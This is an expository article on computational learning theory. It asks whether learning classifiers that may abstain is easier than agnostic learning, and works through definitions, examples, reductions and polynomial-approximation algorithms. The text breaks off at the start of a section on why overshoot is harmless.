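# Whether learning with the option to abstain is easier than learning that must always predict

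## The two learning tasks and what "easier" means

Computational learning theory studies which rules a program can learn from examples, and how much data and computing time it needs to learn them. In most of the theory, the program must produce a classifier that gives a definite answer on every input. A smaller line of work lets the classifier abstain by giving a third output, "unknown". The answers it does give must almost never be wrong, and it should abstain as rarely as possible. Spam filtering and medical diagnosis are the usual motivating cases.

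It is not obvious which task is harder, because a learner that may abstain can decline to answer difficult inputs but must meet a far stricter standard on the ones it does answer. The first evidence that learning with abstention can be strictly easier was an algorithm for majority functions in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014). Judging that evidence requires exact definitions of both tasks and care with the word "easier".

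### Examples, labels and concept classes

An example is an input x and a label y, either positive or negative. The inputs are strings of n bits or lists of n real numbers. In a spam filter, each bit might record whether a certain word occurs in the message. Examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know. The learner uses a batch of examples to produce a hypothesis h, a rule for labelling future inputs from the same distribution.

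A hypothesis h makes a false positive when it gives a positive answer on a negative example, and a false negative when it gives a negative answer on a positive example. The probabilities of these errors on a fresh example from D are false+(h) and false−(h). Both are fractions of all examples, so they add up to the total error rate, err(h), if h always answers.

A concept is a function from inputs to labels, and a concept class C is a set of such functions. The theory compares the learner's hypothesis with the best member of C, but the hypothesis need not belong to C. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that usually the only restriction is that the hypothesis must not take too long to evaluate on an input.

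Six classes matter for the comparison between the two tasks. The last column of the table shows one member of each class evaluated on the five-bit input 1 0 1 1 0, where 1 means positive or true and 0 means negative or false.

| Class | Rule | One member, on the input 1 0 1 1 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctions | OR of input bits or their negations | x2 OR x4 gives 1 |
| Conjunctions | AND of input bits or their negations | x1 AND NOT x2 gives 1 |
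| DNF formulas | OR of conjunctions | (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND NOT x5) gives 1 |
| Halfspaces | Is a weighted sum of the inputs at least some threshold? | 3·x1 − 2·x3 + x5 ≥ 2 gives 0, since the sum is 1 |
| Majorities | The more common value among a chosen subset of the bits | Majority of x1, x2, x5 gives 0 |
| Parities | Does a chosen subset of the bits hold an odd number of ones? | Parity of x1, x3, x4 gives 1 |

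The classes overlap. A conjunction is a DNF formula with a single term. Disjunctions, conjunctions and majorities are all halfspaces, and majorities are especially simple ones because each bit has weight 0 or 1. A parity of two or more bits is not a halfspace. DNF formulas of unlimited length can express every function on n bits, so researchers limit the number of terms, usually to a polynomial in n. Kanade and Thaler's class of majorities has one function for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the bits.

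### Five definitions

Leslie Valiant introduced the oldest of the models, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. In this model, some concept in C labels every example correctly. The learner receives two small numbers, ε and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ it must output a hypothesis with error at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples, and the ε for rare inputs that a finite sample is likely to miss.

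Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some concept in C fits the labels. The labels may follow no rule at all, and the same input may appear once with a positive label and once with a negative one. Because zero error may be impossible, the learner aims for an error rate close to opt, the lowest error rate of any concept in C. It must label every input and have an error rate of at most opt + ε.

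In *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (2009), Kalai, Kanade and Mansour kept the arbitrary labels but changed the benchmark. Their positive reliable learner is compared only with concepts in C that make no false positives on D. The lowest false negative rate among these concepts is opt+. The learner's false positive rate must be at most ε, and its false negative rate at most ε above opt+. Negative reliable learning swaps the two kinds of error, with opt− as the lowest false positive rate among concepts that make no false negatives.

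The learner in these models is allowed some slack on the error it must avoid, but it is compared only with concepts that never make that error. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, identify this as the difference from ordinary agnostic learning. If every concept in C made some false positives, opt+ would be a minimum over an empty set. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, therefore assume that C contains the always-negative function, which never makes a false positive, and the always-positive function, which never makes a false negative.

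Fully reliable learning uses partial classifiers, which can abstain by outputting "?" (for "unknown") instead of positive or negative. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour construct a benchmark for such classifiers from two concepts in an ordinary concept class C, where c+ has no false positives and c− has no false negatives. The pair outputs the shared label wherever the two concepts agree and "?" wherever they differ.

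Such a pair never errs, for a simple reason. A positive output of c+ is always correct, because c+ makes no false positives. A negative output of c− is always correct, because c− makes no false negatives. Every answer on which the two agree is one of these. Where they differ, c+ is negative and c− is positive, and neither output carries any guarantee. (The opposite split cannot occur, except with probability zero, since it would make the true label both positive and negative.)

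Write ?(h) for the probability that h abstains, and opt? for the lowest abstention rate of any such error-free pair. For a partial classifier, err(h) counts only wrong answers, so error, abstention and correct answers together make up 100%. The five requirements, each to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, are then:

| Task | Labels | What the hypothesis h must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | Some concept in C is always right | err(h) ≤ ε |
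| Agnostic | Arbitrary | err(h) ≤ opt + ε |
| Positive reliable | Arbitrary | false+(h) ≤ ε and false−(h) ≤ opt+ + ε |
| Negative reliable | Arbitrary | false−(h) ≤ ε and false+(h) ≤ opt− + ε |
| Fully reliable | Arbitrary | err(h) ≤ ε and ?(h) ≤ opt? + ε |

The second condition in the last row rules out the cheap solution of abstaining everywhere, unless the class can do no better itself.

In the distribution-free version of each task, the learner must succeed for every distribution D. A less demanding version fixes the distribution of the inputs in advance, for example as a Gaussian, and leaves the labels arbitrary. Because the learner can use its knowledge of the input distribution, a task that seems infeasible in the distribution-free version may become feasible for Gaussian inputs.

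### Ten points on a line

Suppose D puts equal weight on the ten points 1, 2, ..., 10 on a line, and let C be the halfspaces on the line. Each halfspace either gives one label to the points left of a cut and the other label to the points right of it, or gives every point the same label.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + |
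| Best forced classifier | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| c+ (no false positives) | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| c− (no false negatives) | − | − | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Partial classifier | − | − | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | + | + |

The best classifier that must always answer cuts between 5 and 6. It misclassifies 3 and 8, and every other halfspace misclassifies at least three points, so opt is 20%.

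A cut with no false positives must lie to the right of the negative point at 8. The resulting c+ misses the positives at 3, 6 and 7, so opt+ is 30%. A cut with no false negatives must lie to the left of the positive point at 3. The resulting c− wrongly accepts 4, 5 and 8, so opt− is also 30%. The two concepts agree on positions 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the pair abstains on the six points from 3 to 8. No other error-free pair abstains on fewer points, so opt? is 60%.

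Because of two stray points, at 3 and 8, the forced classifier makes two errors, while the partial classifier makes none but abstains six times. In this example, the partial classifier is better only if an error is more than three times as bad as an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the same contrast in the plane. Their error-free classifier is a "sandwich", with a layer of "?" between a positive region and a negative region.

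The benchmark opt? is always at least twice opt, not only on these ten points. The two concepts in an error-free pair are both right where they agree, and exactly one is wrong where they differ. The pair's abstention rate is therefore the sum of the two concepts' error rates, here 30% plus 30%, and neither error rate can be below opt.

It can also be far more than twice. Suppose some concept in C labels every input correctly, and then random noise flips each label with probability 10%. The best forced classifier has an error rate of 10%, but an error-free classifier must abstain on every input, because every input sometimes carries the wrong label. So opt? is 100%, and a learner meets the fully reliable requirement by abstaining on everything.

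"Easier" here means that a learner needs less effort to reach its own target, not that it is more accurate. The two learners have different targets, and on noisy data the abstaining learner's target may be very modest. With ε at 10%, an agnostic learner succeeds on the ten points with any hypothesis whose error is at most 30%, while a fully reliable learner needs an error of at most 10% and an abstention rate of at most 70%. When some concept in C fits the data perfectly, the difference in targets disappears, because that concept can serve as both c+ and c−, and opt, opt+, opt− and opt? are all zero.

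The founding papers define the pair differently, although the definitions look alike. The 2009 definition requires one concept to make no false positives and the other to make no false negatives. Kanade and Thaler's definition is looser and allows any two concepts from C that are correct wherever they agree. Suppose eight equally likely points, numbered 1 to 8, have the labels − − + + + + − −. Under the looser definition, the pair can be a halfspace that is positive from point 3 upwards and another that is positive up to point 6. These agree only on the four middle points, where they are right, so the pair abstains half the time. Under the 2009 definition, c+ has to be the always-negative function, since every other halfspace makes a false positive, and the best pair abstains on six of the eight points.

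The stricter 2009 definition is safer to use because Kanade and Thaler's own fully reliable algorithm, which combines a positive reliable learner with a negative reliable one, can fall short of the looser benchmark on data like these eight points. Kalai and Kanade also use the 2009 definition.

### Three meanings of "easier"

One learning task can be easier than another because it takes less computing time, fewer examples, or fewer labels. A task that is easier in one of these ways may not be easier in the others.

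The number of examples needed depends mainly on how rich the class is. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the concepts in the class can label in every possible way. Halfspaces on n real numbers have VC dimension n + 1.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the optimal number of examples for a class of VC dimension d, up to constant factors, as (d + log(1/δ))/ε for PAC learning and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for agnostic learning. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, these are about 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples, ignoring constants and the δ term. The partial concepts in the title are undefined on some inputs, but the learner must still predict on every input.

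The higher price comes from data that no concept fits. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, showed how the two rates join up. After m examples, their learner's error exceeds opt by at most a constant times

√(opt · (d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

When opt is zero, the first term vanishes and leaves the PAC rate, which requires fewer examples. As opt grows, the first term comes to dominate and produces the ε² in the agnostic sample count.

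A factor of 1/ε matters in practice, but it is small by the standards of learning theory. Kalai and Kanade note that the number of examples needed for PAC, reliable and agnostic learning is polynomially related to the VC dimension. The option to abstain therefore cannot reduce the number of examples needed from exponential to polynomial.

Labels are counted separately because unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, while each label takes a person's work or an experiment. A learner that chooses which inputs to have labelled might need far fewer labels but no fewer inputs and no less time.

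Much larger gaps are possible in computing time. Servedio gives a bound for a finite class C of |C| concepts: with probability at least 1 − δ, any concept in C that agrees with (1/ε)(ln |C| + ln(1/δ)) noise-free examples has an error of at most ε. Majorities on 100 bits form a class of 2¹⁰⁰ concepts, so with ε and δ both at 1%, about 7,400 examples are enough. But trying each concept in turn to find the right one could take some 40 trillion years at a billion concepts per second.

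A majority is a halfspace, so each labelled example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights. When the labels are noise-free, linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time. With arbitrary labels, such weights may not exist, and this method fails. The data still contain enough information to identify a nearly optimal concept, but computing it is difficult.

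The central question is therefore about running time. Learning theorists usually call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Kanade and Thaler omit this condition from their definitions because most of their algorithms take longer than polynomial time, and they compare running times directly. A bound on time also limits the number of examples, since an algorithm that runs for t steps can read at most t of them, but a bound on the number of examples does not similarly limit the running time.

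Showing that the abstaining task is strictly easier in this sense requires a fast algorithm for it and a reason to believe that no equally fast agnostic learner exists. The second is much harder to find. The weakest evidence is that nobody has found a faster agnostic algorithm. Stronger evidence is a proof that such an algorithm would also solve a long-standing open problem, or a proof that rules out a broad family of algorithms.

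## Why reliable learning is never harder than agnostic learning

Kalai and colleagues proved that any efficient agnostic learner for a class can be turned into an efficient reliable learner for the same class. Their method randomly changes some labels before passing the data to the agnostic learner, to make false positives count more toward the error. So if one of the two tasks is strictly easier, it must be reliable learning.

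### Making false positives expensive

To learn a class with almost no false positives, to within ε:

1. Draw examples as usual and leave every negative label alone.
2. Flip each positive label to negative with probability 1/2 − ε/4.
3. Run the agnostic learner on the altered examples, with accuracy ε²/2 instead of ε, and output its hypothesis.

With ε = 0.1, this means flipping 47.5% of the positive labels and requiring the agnostic learner to come within 0.005 of the best error rate. The table shows the chance that an answer differs from the altered label.

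| Original label | Answer | Chance of disagreement | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | Positive | 1/2 − ε/4 | 0.475 |
| Positive | Negative | 1/2 + ε/4 | 0.525 |

A false positive counts as a full error. On a positive example, even the right answer counts as 0.475 of an error, and the wrong one counts as 0.525, so a false negative adds a net error of 0.05, or ε/2 in general. A false positive now adds 20 times as much error as a false negative.

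Write p for the fraction of examples that were originally positive, and err′(h) for the error rate on the altered data. Adding up the rows gives

err′(h) = false+(h) + (ε/2) · false−(h) + (1/2 − ε/4) · p.

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so it has no influence on which one is best. Now let c be the concept with no false positives and the fewest false negatives, opt+. The agnostic learner guarantees that err′(h) is at most err′(c) + ε²/2. Substituting the formula on both sides and cancelling the last term leaves

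false+(h) + (ε/2) · false−(h) ≤ (ε/2) · opt+ + ε²/2.

Both requirements of positive reliable learning follow from this inequality. Dropping false+(h) and dividing by ε/2 gives false−(h) ≤ opt+ + ε. Dropping the false−(h) term instead gives false+(h) ≤ (ε/2) · opt+ + ε²/2, which is never more than ε and is at most 0.055 when ε is 0.1.

The ranking changes in the example of ten points on a line. Half of the points are positive, so the constant term is 23.75% when ε = 0.1.

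| Halfspace | False positives | False negatives | Original error | Error on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from 6 upwards | 10% | 10% | 20% | 34.25% |
| Positive from 9 upwards (c+) | 0% | 30% | 30% | 25.25% |
| Always negative | 0% | 50% | 50% | 26.25% |

The best forced classifier now has the highest error rate of the three, and c+ has the lowest. The always-negative function's error rate is one percentage point higher than that of c+. The agnostic learner must come within half a point of the best error rate, so it cannot simply label everything negative.

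The trick requires an agnostic learner rather than a PAC learner. Even if the original data were noise-free, the flipped labels would generally fit no concept in the class, and only an agnostic learner has a guarantee on such data. The trick leaves the inputs unchanged, so an agnostic learner that works only for one input distribution, such as a Gaussian, becomes a reliable learner for that same distribution. The trick also works with membership queries, where the learner picks an input and asks for its label, because the label can be flipped after the learner receives it.

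The conversion runs the agnostic learner at accuracy ε²/2 instead of ε. An agnostic learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so going from 0.1 to 0.005 multiplies that number by 400. A running time polynomial in 1/ε stays polynomial, but some agnostic learners have ε in the exponent, and a running time of n^(1/ε²) would grow to n^(4/ε⁴). So "never harder" applies to polynomial time, and the conversion can make other running times much longer.

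### From two one-sided learners to one that abstains

The same method gives a negative reliable learner if it instead flips negative labels and keeps positive ones. A fully reliable learner runs both one-sided learners with accuracy ε/4 and failure probability δ/2, then combines their outputs, h+ and h−, into a partial classifier by the same rule used for c+ and c−.

The combined classifier gives a wrong positive answer only when h+ gives a false positive, and a wrong negative answer only when h− gives a false negative. Each happens with probability at most ε/4, so the total error is at most ε/2, half of what the definition allows.

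As with c+ and c−, the abstention rate is at most the sum of the error rates of h+ and h−. h+ has a false positive rate of at most ε/4 and a false negative rate of at most opt+ + ε/4, so its error rate is at most opt+ + ε/2. By symmetry, the error rate of h− is at most opt− + ε/2. The abstention rate is therefore at most opt+ + opt− + ε. The best error-free pair consists of the best c+ and the best c−, so opt? equals opt+ + opt−. The combined hypothesis thus abstains at most ε more often than that pair.

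On the ten points, with ε = 0.1, each one-sided hypothesis has an error rate of at most 35%. Their combination is wrong at most 5% of the time and abstains at most 70% of the time, while the best pair abstains 60% of the time.

However, the accuracy requirement gets stricter at each step. Each one-sided learner must be accurate to within 0.025, so it must call the agnostic learner with accuracy 0.0003. At the 1/ε² rate, this takes about 100,000 times as many examples as agnostic learning to within 0.1. The increase doesn't affect the theoretical result, but it is a good reason to look for reliable learners that don't use an agnostic one.

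Reliable learning is also no easier than PAC learning. When some concept in C labels every example correctly, opt+ is zero, so a positive reliable learner outputs a hypothesis that makes each kind of error at most ε of the time. Running the learner with accuracy ε/2 keeps the total error rate to at most ε, as PAC learning requires. A fully reliable learner also works, because on noise-free data it errs at most ε of the time and abstains at most ε of the time. Replacing every "?" with an arbitrary answer therefore gives an error rate of at most 2ε.

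Reliable learning is therefore between PAC and agnostic learning in difficulty, and for a particular class it may be as easy as PAC learning or as hard as agnostic learning.

### Unequal costs and tolerated errors

The label-flipping trick turns a reliable learning problem into one where the two kinds of error carry different penalties. Statisticians and machine learning researchers had studied such problems long before 2009. In cost-sensitive learning, the user sets a penalty for each kind of error, and the learner tries to minimise the expected total penalty. Equal penalties give the agnostic objective, while an infinite penalty for false positives and a penalty of one for false negatives give positive reliability.

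The Neyman–Pearson criterion from hypothesis testing is to minimise false negatives while keeping the false positive rate below a given bound, instead of assigning a penalty to each false positive. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold. For a spam filter, the ratio measures how much more probable a message is among spam than among legitimate mail, and the filter should block messages whose ratio exceeds the threshold.

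This theorem identifies the best classifier when the two probabilities are known, but a learner has only a sample. With 100 input bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and nearly all of them never appear in the data, so the learner cannot estimate the ratio for each input. It has to search a restricted class such as the halfspaces, which raises the computational problem again. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) notes that weighting the two errors differently in the loss generally leads to a non-convex optimisation problem, for which standard methods are not guaranteed to find the best solution in reasonable time. Both older approaches define the learner's goal but do not establish how long it takes to reach it.

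Kalai and colleagues also defined tolerant reliability, in which the user sets maximum rates τ+ and τ− of false positives and false negatives, and the learner tries to give as many correct answers as it can within those limits. Its performance is compared with that of "sandwich" classifiers, which are pairs of classifiers c+ and c− such that c− is positive wherever c+ is. Setting both limits to zero gives full reliability.

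A small error tolerance can prevent many abstentions. The error-free pair abstains on six of the ten points. Allowing one false positive (τ+ = 10%) lets c+ start at 6 instead of 9, and the sandwich then abstains only on points 3, 4 and 5. Allowing one false negative as well removes the remaining abstentions and gives the best forced classifier.

For halfspace sandwiches on inputs distributed uniformly over a ball, Kalai and colleagues gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε. It uses linear programming to fit two polynomials of degree about 1/ε², one approximating c+ and the other c−. The constraints keep the two error rates near their limits and restrict how often the first polynomial exceeds the second. The output is usually positive where both polynomials are near 1, negative where both are near 0, and "?" in between.

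Besides the flipping trick, the proof needs a benchmark concept that never makes false positives. If the benchmark makes them at a rate τ, the same derivation gives false−(h) ≤ opt+ + ε + 2τ/ε, where opt+ is now the benchmark's false negative rate. With ε at 0.1 and τ at only 1%, the additional term 2τ/ε is 20 percentage points. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives evidence that approximate versions of the task are hard even for simple halfspaces.

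### Learning disjunctions by elimination

For disjunctions, a positive reliable learner doesn't need an agnostic learner. Kanade and Thaler analyse an algorithm that ignores the positive examples and starts with the OR of all literals (the input bits and their negations). For each negative example, it deletes the literals that are true on that example, since any one of them would cause a false positive.

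Take four bits and five examples. The inputs 0100 and 0001 are negative, and 1001, 0110 and 0101 are positive.

| Step | Literals deleted | Literals left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | x1, NOT x1, x2, NOT x2, x3, NOT x3, x4, NOT x4 |
| Negative example 0100 | NOT x1, x2, NOT x3, NOT x4 | x1, NOT x2, x3, x4 |
| Negative example 0001 | NOT x2, x4 | x1, x3 |

The result is x1 OR x3. It rejects both negative examples, accepts 1001 and 0110, and misses 0101. No disjunction can do better without a false positive, because every literal that is true on 0101 is also true on one of the negative examples.

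If a disjunction makes no false positives on the sample, all its literals survive the deletions. The output contains every surviving literal, so it accepts everything that any such disjunction accepts and has the fewest false negatives among them. Kanade and Thaler show that a number of examples proportional to n/ε² is enough to extend this result from the sample to fresh data. The algorithm runs in polynomial time.

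The method extends to k-DNF formulas, in which every term has at most k literals, by treating each possible term as a new input bit. With 100 bits and k = 2, there are 20,000 such terms, and the algorithm deletes those that are true on any negative example.

Agnostic learning of disjunctions is far slower with every known method. The standard algorithm takes about 2^(√n) steps, and *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) reduced this to about 2^(n^(1/3)). Suppose the input 1000 appears once with a stray negative label. Elimination correctly deletes x1, because any disjunction containing x1 would now produce a false positive. An agnostic learner, by contrast, must determine whether including x1 makes more predictions right than wrong. That depends on which other literals are in the disjunction, and the number of combinations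 is exponential.

Elimination controls only false positives, so this contrast does not show that abstention helps. A fully reliable learner for disjunctions would also have to control false negatives. That problem mirrors positive reliable learning of conjunctions, for which Kalai and Kanade report evidence of hardness.

### DNF formulas and the first hint of a gap

Elimination works because an OR makes no false positives exactly when none of its parts does, so the learner can check each part separately. Kalai and colleagues extended the idea from single literals to any class C with an efficient agnostic learner, showing that ORs of s concepts from C are positive reliably learnable.

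The algorithm builds the OR one hypothesis at a time, starting from the always-negative function. In each round, it applies the flipping trick to the inputs that the current OR still rejects, and adds a hypothesis that makes almost no false positives on them and accepts nearly as much as the best single concept in C. The agnostic learner may only work on the full input distribution, so the algorithm replaces the labels on all other inputs with coin flips. Every hypothesis is wrong half the time on those inputs, so they don't affect the comparison between hypotheses.

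To bound the number of rounds, let φ be the best OR of s concepts that makes no false positives. At least one of these concepts must accept at least 1/s of the inputs that φ accepts and the current OR does not. Each round therefore covers about 1/s of the inputs still missed, so s · ln(2/ε) rounds are enough. With s = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 30 rounds.

This theorem applies to DNF formulas because each term is a conjunction, and a small decision tree can express any conjunction. Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and Adam Klivans showed in 2008 how to learn decision trees agnostically in polynomial time, given membership queries and uniformly distributed inputs. DNF formulas with s terms are therefore positive reliably learnable under the same conditions, in time polynomial in n, s, 1/ε and 1/δ.

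Nobody knew how to learn DNF formulas agnostically in polynomial time under those conditions. Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans had posed this as an open problem in *A Query Algorithm for Agnostically Learning DNF?*. It is still open. In November 2026, Paraashar and Saurabh (2026) described even the fixed-accuracy case as a long-standing open question in *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations*. *Mansour's Conjecture Is True for Random DNF Formulas* gives polynomial-time algorithms, also at fixed accuracy, for randomly chosen formulas and for those in which each variable appears only a constant number of times.

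DNF gave the first sign that a reliable task could be easier than the agnostic one, but it is weak evidence of a large gap. For formulas of polynomial size, the decision-tree algorithm already learns agnostically in time n^O(log(1/ε) · log log n). At fixed accuracy, the exponent grows only with log log n, which is less than 5 for a million input bits. The gap at fixed accuracy would close entirely if a conjecture by Yishay Mansour were true. Any function on bits is a weighted sum of parities, and Mansour conjectured that t^O(log(1/ε)) of these parities are enough to closely approximate a DNF formula with t terms. Paraashar and Saurabh note that the agnostic learner would then run in polynomial time at any fixed accuracy.

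There is also reason to expect that agnostically learning DNF formulas is hard when ε is part of the input. By the AND counterpart of the OR theorem, an efficient agnostic learner for DNF formulas would give a negative reliable learner for ANDs of DNF formulas, and hence a PAC learner for them. These ANDs are circuits with three layers of gates, and PAC learning them is challenging even when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

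Kalai and colleagues could not extend their DNF algorithm to general error costs, and they remarked that demanding almost no false positives seems to make the problem much simpler. But that demand limits only one kind of error, and their algorithm produces a classifier that always answers. The OR theorem does not supply a negative reliable learner for DNF formulas to combine with theirs, so whether learning with abstention could also be easier remained open.

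## Learning from one-sided polynomial approximations

Kanade and Thaler's fully reliable learner for majorities fits a polynomial to the data by linear programming, without calling an agnostic learner. Several older learning algorithms also fit polynomials this way, but here the polynomial has to stay close to the concept on only one of the two labels. Such polynomials can have a much lower degree than those used for agnostic learning, and the degree largely determines the running time.

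### Polynomials as halfspaces with more inputs

From here on, an input bit is +1 for true and −1 for false, and a label is +1 for positive and −1 for negative. A polynomial in the bits is a weighted sum of monomials such as x1, x2·x5 and x1·x3·x4. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006) point out in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* that no bit needs to occur twice in a monomial, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1.

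A learner can compute all monomials of degree at most d and use them as new inputs, or features. A polynomial of degree d in the original inputs is then a linear function of the features. For example, the parity of two bits equals −x1·x2, so it is a halfspace once x1·x2 is a feature, although it is not a halfspace in the original inputs.

The number of features grows roughly as n^d. With 100 bits, there are 5,051 monomials of degree at most 2 and about 19 trillion of degree at most 10. Every function on n bits equals some polynomial of degree n, but at that degree there are 2ⁿ features, as many as there are possible inputs, so the method helps only when a much lower degree is enough.

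For PAC learning, the polynomial only needs the right sign. The threshold degree of a function is the least degree of a polynomial that is positive on its positive inputs and negative on its negative ones. If every concept in a class has threshold degree at most d, linear programming finds a polynomial with the right sign on every noise-free example, just as it finds the weights of a halfspace. Servedio gives the running time as n^O(d). DNF formulas with polynomially many terms have threshold degree of about n^(1/3), and this bound gives the fastest known PAC learner for them.

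A low threshold degree is enough for fast PAC learning, but it isn't necessary. The parity of all n bits has threshold degree n, the highest possible, yet a learner can quickly learn parity functions by solving linear equations.

### L1 regression for arbitrary labels

When the labels are arbitrary, there may be no polynomial with the right sign on every example. Kalai, Klivans and colleagues therefore look for the polynomial that is closest to the labels on average. Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, write out this method, L1 polynomial regression, in two steps:

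1. Find the polynomial p of degree at most d that minimises the average of |p(x) − y| over the sample.
2. Choose the threshold t between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest errors on the sample when the answer is positive for p(x) ≥ t and negative otherwise.

This works if every concept in the class has a polynomial of degree at most d that stays within ε of it. Let c be the best concept, with error rate opt, and let p* be its polynomial. Then p* is within ε of the label where c is right and within 2 + ε where c is wrong, so the average distance between p* and the labels is at most 2·opt + ε. The fitted polynomial is at least as close to the labels on the sample as p* is.

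The second step halves this number. If t were chosen at random, the probability of a wrong answer on an example would be at most |p(x) − y|/2. So a random threshold has an expected error of at most opt + ε/2, and the best threshold is at least as good. The remaining ε/2 allows for sampling error.

With squared instead of absolute distances, the corresponding guarantee for uniformly distributed inputs is only 8·opt + ε, which is worse than guessing once opt exceeds 6.25%. Klivans and Meka (2013), in *Moment-Matching Polynomials*, attribute the method's tolerance of noise to the change from squared to absolute error.

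If the input distribution is fixed, p* only has to be close to c on average. A distribution-free learner must allow for a distribution that puts all its weight on the inputs where p* is furthest from c, so p* has to be close to c on every input. The lowest degree that achieves this, with an error of 1/3 by convention, is the approximate degree of c. For an OR of n bits this degree is about √n, which is why the standard agnostic learner for disjunctions takes about 2^(√n) steps.

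### One-sided approximate degree

Bun and Thaler (2013), in *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits*, introduced a measure that lies between threshold degree and approximate degree. They used it to prove that certain functions have no good low-degree approximation. Kanade and Thaler were the first to use it for an algorithm, and they distinguish its positive version from its negative one.

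| Measure | Value of p on positive inputs | Value of p on negative inputs | Learning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold degree | Above 0 | Below 0 | PAC |
| Positive one-sided approximate degree | At least 1 − ε | Within ε of −1 | Positive reliable |
| Negative one-sided approximate degree | Within ε of 1 | At most −1 + ε | Negative reliable |
| Approximate degree | Within ε of 1 | Within ε of −1 | Agnostic |

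For approximate degree, p must be close to +1 on positive inputs and close to −1 on negative inputs. For threshold degree, p only needs the correct sign. A positive one-sided approximation must still be close to −1 on negative inputs, but it can take any value above about +1 on positive inputs, such as 3 or 3,000. A negative one-sided approximation must be close to +1 on positive inputs and can take any value below about −1 on negative inputs.

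For an OR of n bits, a polynomial of degree 1 is enough:

p(x) = −1 + (1 + x1) + (1 + x2) + ... + (1 + xn).

With k true bits, p(x) is 2k − 1. This is −1 when every bit is false and at least 1 otherwise, reaching 199 when 100 bits are all true. So p is a positive one-sided approximation with no error.

The negative version is much harder for OR. The polynomial must stay close to 1 on every input with at least one true bit, then fall to about −1 or below on the single input with none. *On the Approximate Non-Deterministic Degree of Total Boolean Functions* (Pednekar and Podder, 2026) gives a short proof that this takes degree of order √n. So the positive one-sided degree of OR equals its threshold degree, while the negative one is about as high as its approximate degree. This fits the elimination algorithm, which controls only false positives.

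The OR polynomial also works with functions in place of bits. Kanade and Thaler replace each xi with a positive one-sided approximation pi of a function fi, which gives a positive one-sided approximation of the OR of all the fi without raising the degree. The sum overshoots when several fi are true, which the definition permits, but the errors add up when all are false. To keep the total error within ε, each of the m approximations must therefore have error at most ε/m.

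### The linear program

Suppose every concept in C has a positive one-sided ε-approximation of degree at most d. Suppose also that the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most W, the weight bound. Kanade and Thaler's learner draws a sample and finds the polynomial p of degree at most d that minimises

the sum of max(0, 1 − p(x)) over the positive examples,

subject to two constraints:

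- p(x) ≤ −1 + ε on every negative example
- the weight of p is at most W

The quantity max(0, 1 − p(x)) is the hinge loss. It is zero when p(x) is at least 1 and grows steadily as p(x) falls below 1. The hinge loss and the absolute values in the weight are not linear, but both can be expressed in a linear program in a standard way. For each positive example, the program adds a variable s with s ≥ 0 and s ≥ 1 − p(x), and minimises the sum of these variables. To express the weight, it writes each coefficient as the difference of two non-negative numbers. The program has on the order of n^d variables.

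The five examples used earlier for the elimination algorithm show how this works. The best disjunction without a false positive was x1 OR x3, whose polynomial is 1 + x1 + x3. On four bits, the polynomials for disjunctions have weight at most 7, so we can take d = 1 and W = 7.

| Input | Label | 1 + x1 + x3 | Hinge loss | 1 + x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | − | −1 | | −1 | |
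| 0001 | − | −1 | | −1 | |
| 1001 | + | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | + | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0101 | + | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both polynomials satisfy the constraints, but the one on the right has no loss. It accepts exactly the inputs with at least two true bits, which is a halfspace but not a disjunction, and it classifies all five examples correctly. The learner may output it because the hypothesis need not belong to C. The best concept's polynomial only guarantees that some solution is at least as good as that polynomial.

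To turn p into a classifier, the learner answers positive if p(x) ≥ 1 and negative if p(x) ≤ −1. In between, it answers positive with probability (1 + p(x))/2, so a value of 0.4 gives a positive answer 70% of the time. On a positive example, the chance of a wrong answer is at most half the hinge loss. On a negative example in the sample, p(x) is at most −1 + ε, so the chance of a false positive is at most ε/2.

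### Why overshoot is harmless here

Let c* be the concept with no false positives and the fewest false negatives, and let p* be its one-sided polynomial. The reliable setting rules out both cases in which overshoot could cause problems.

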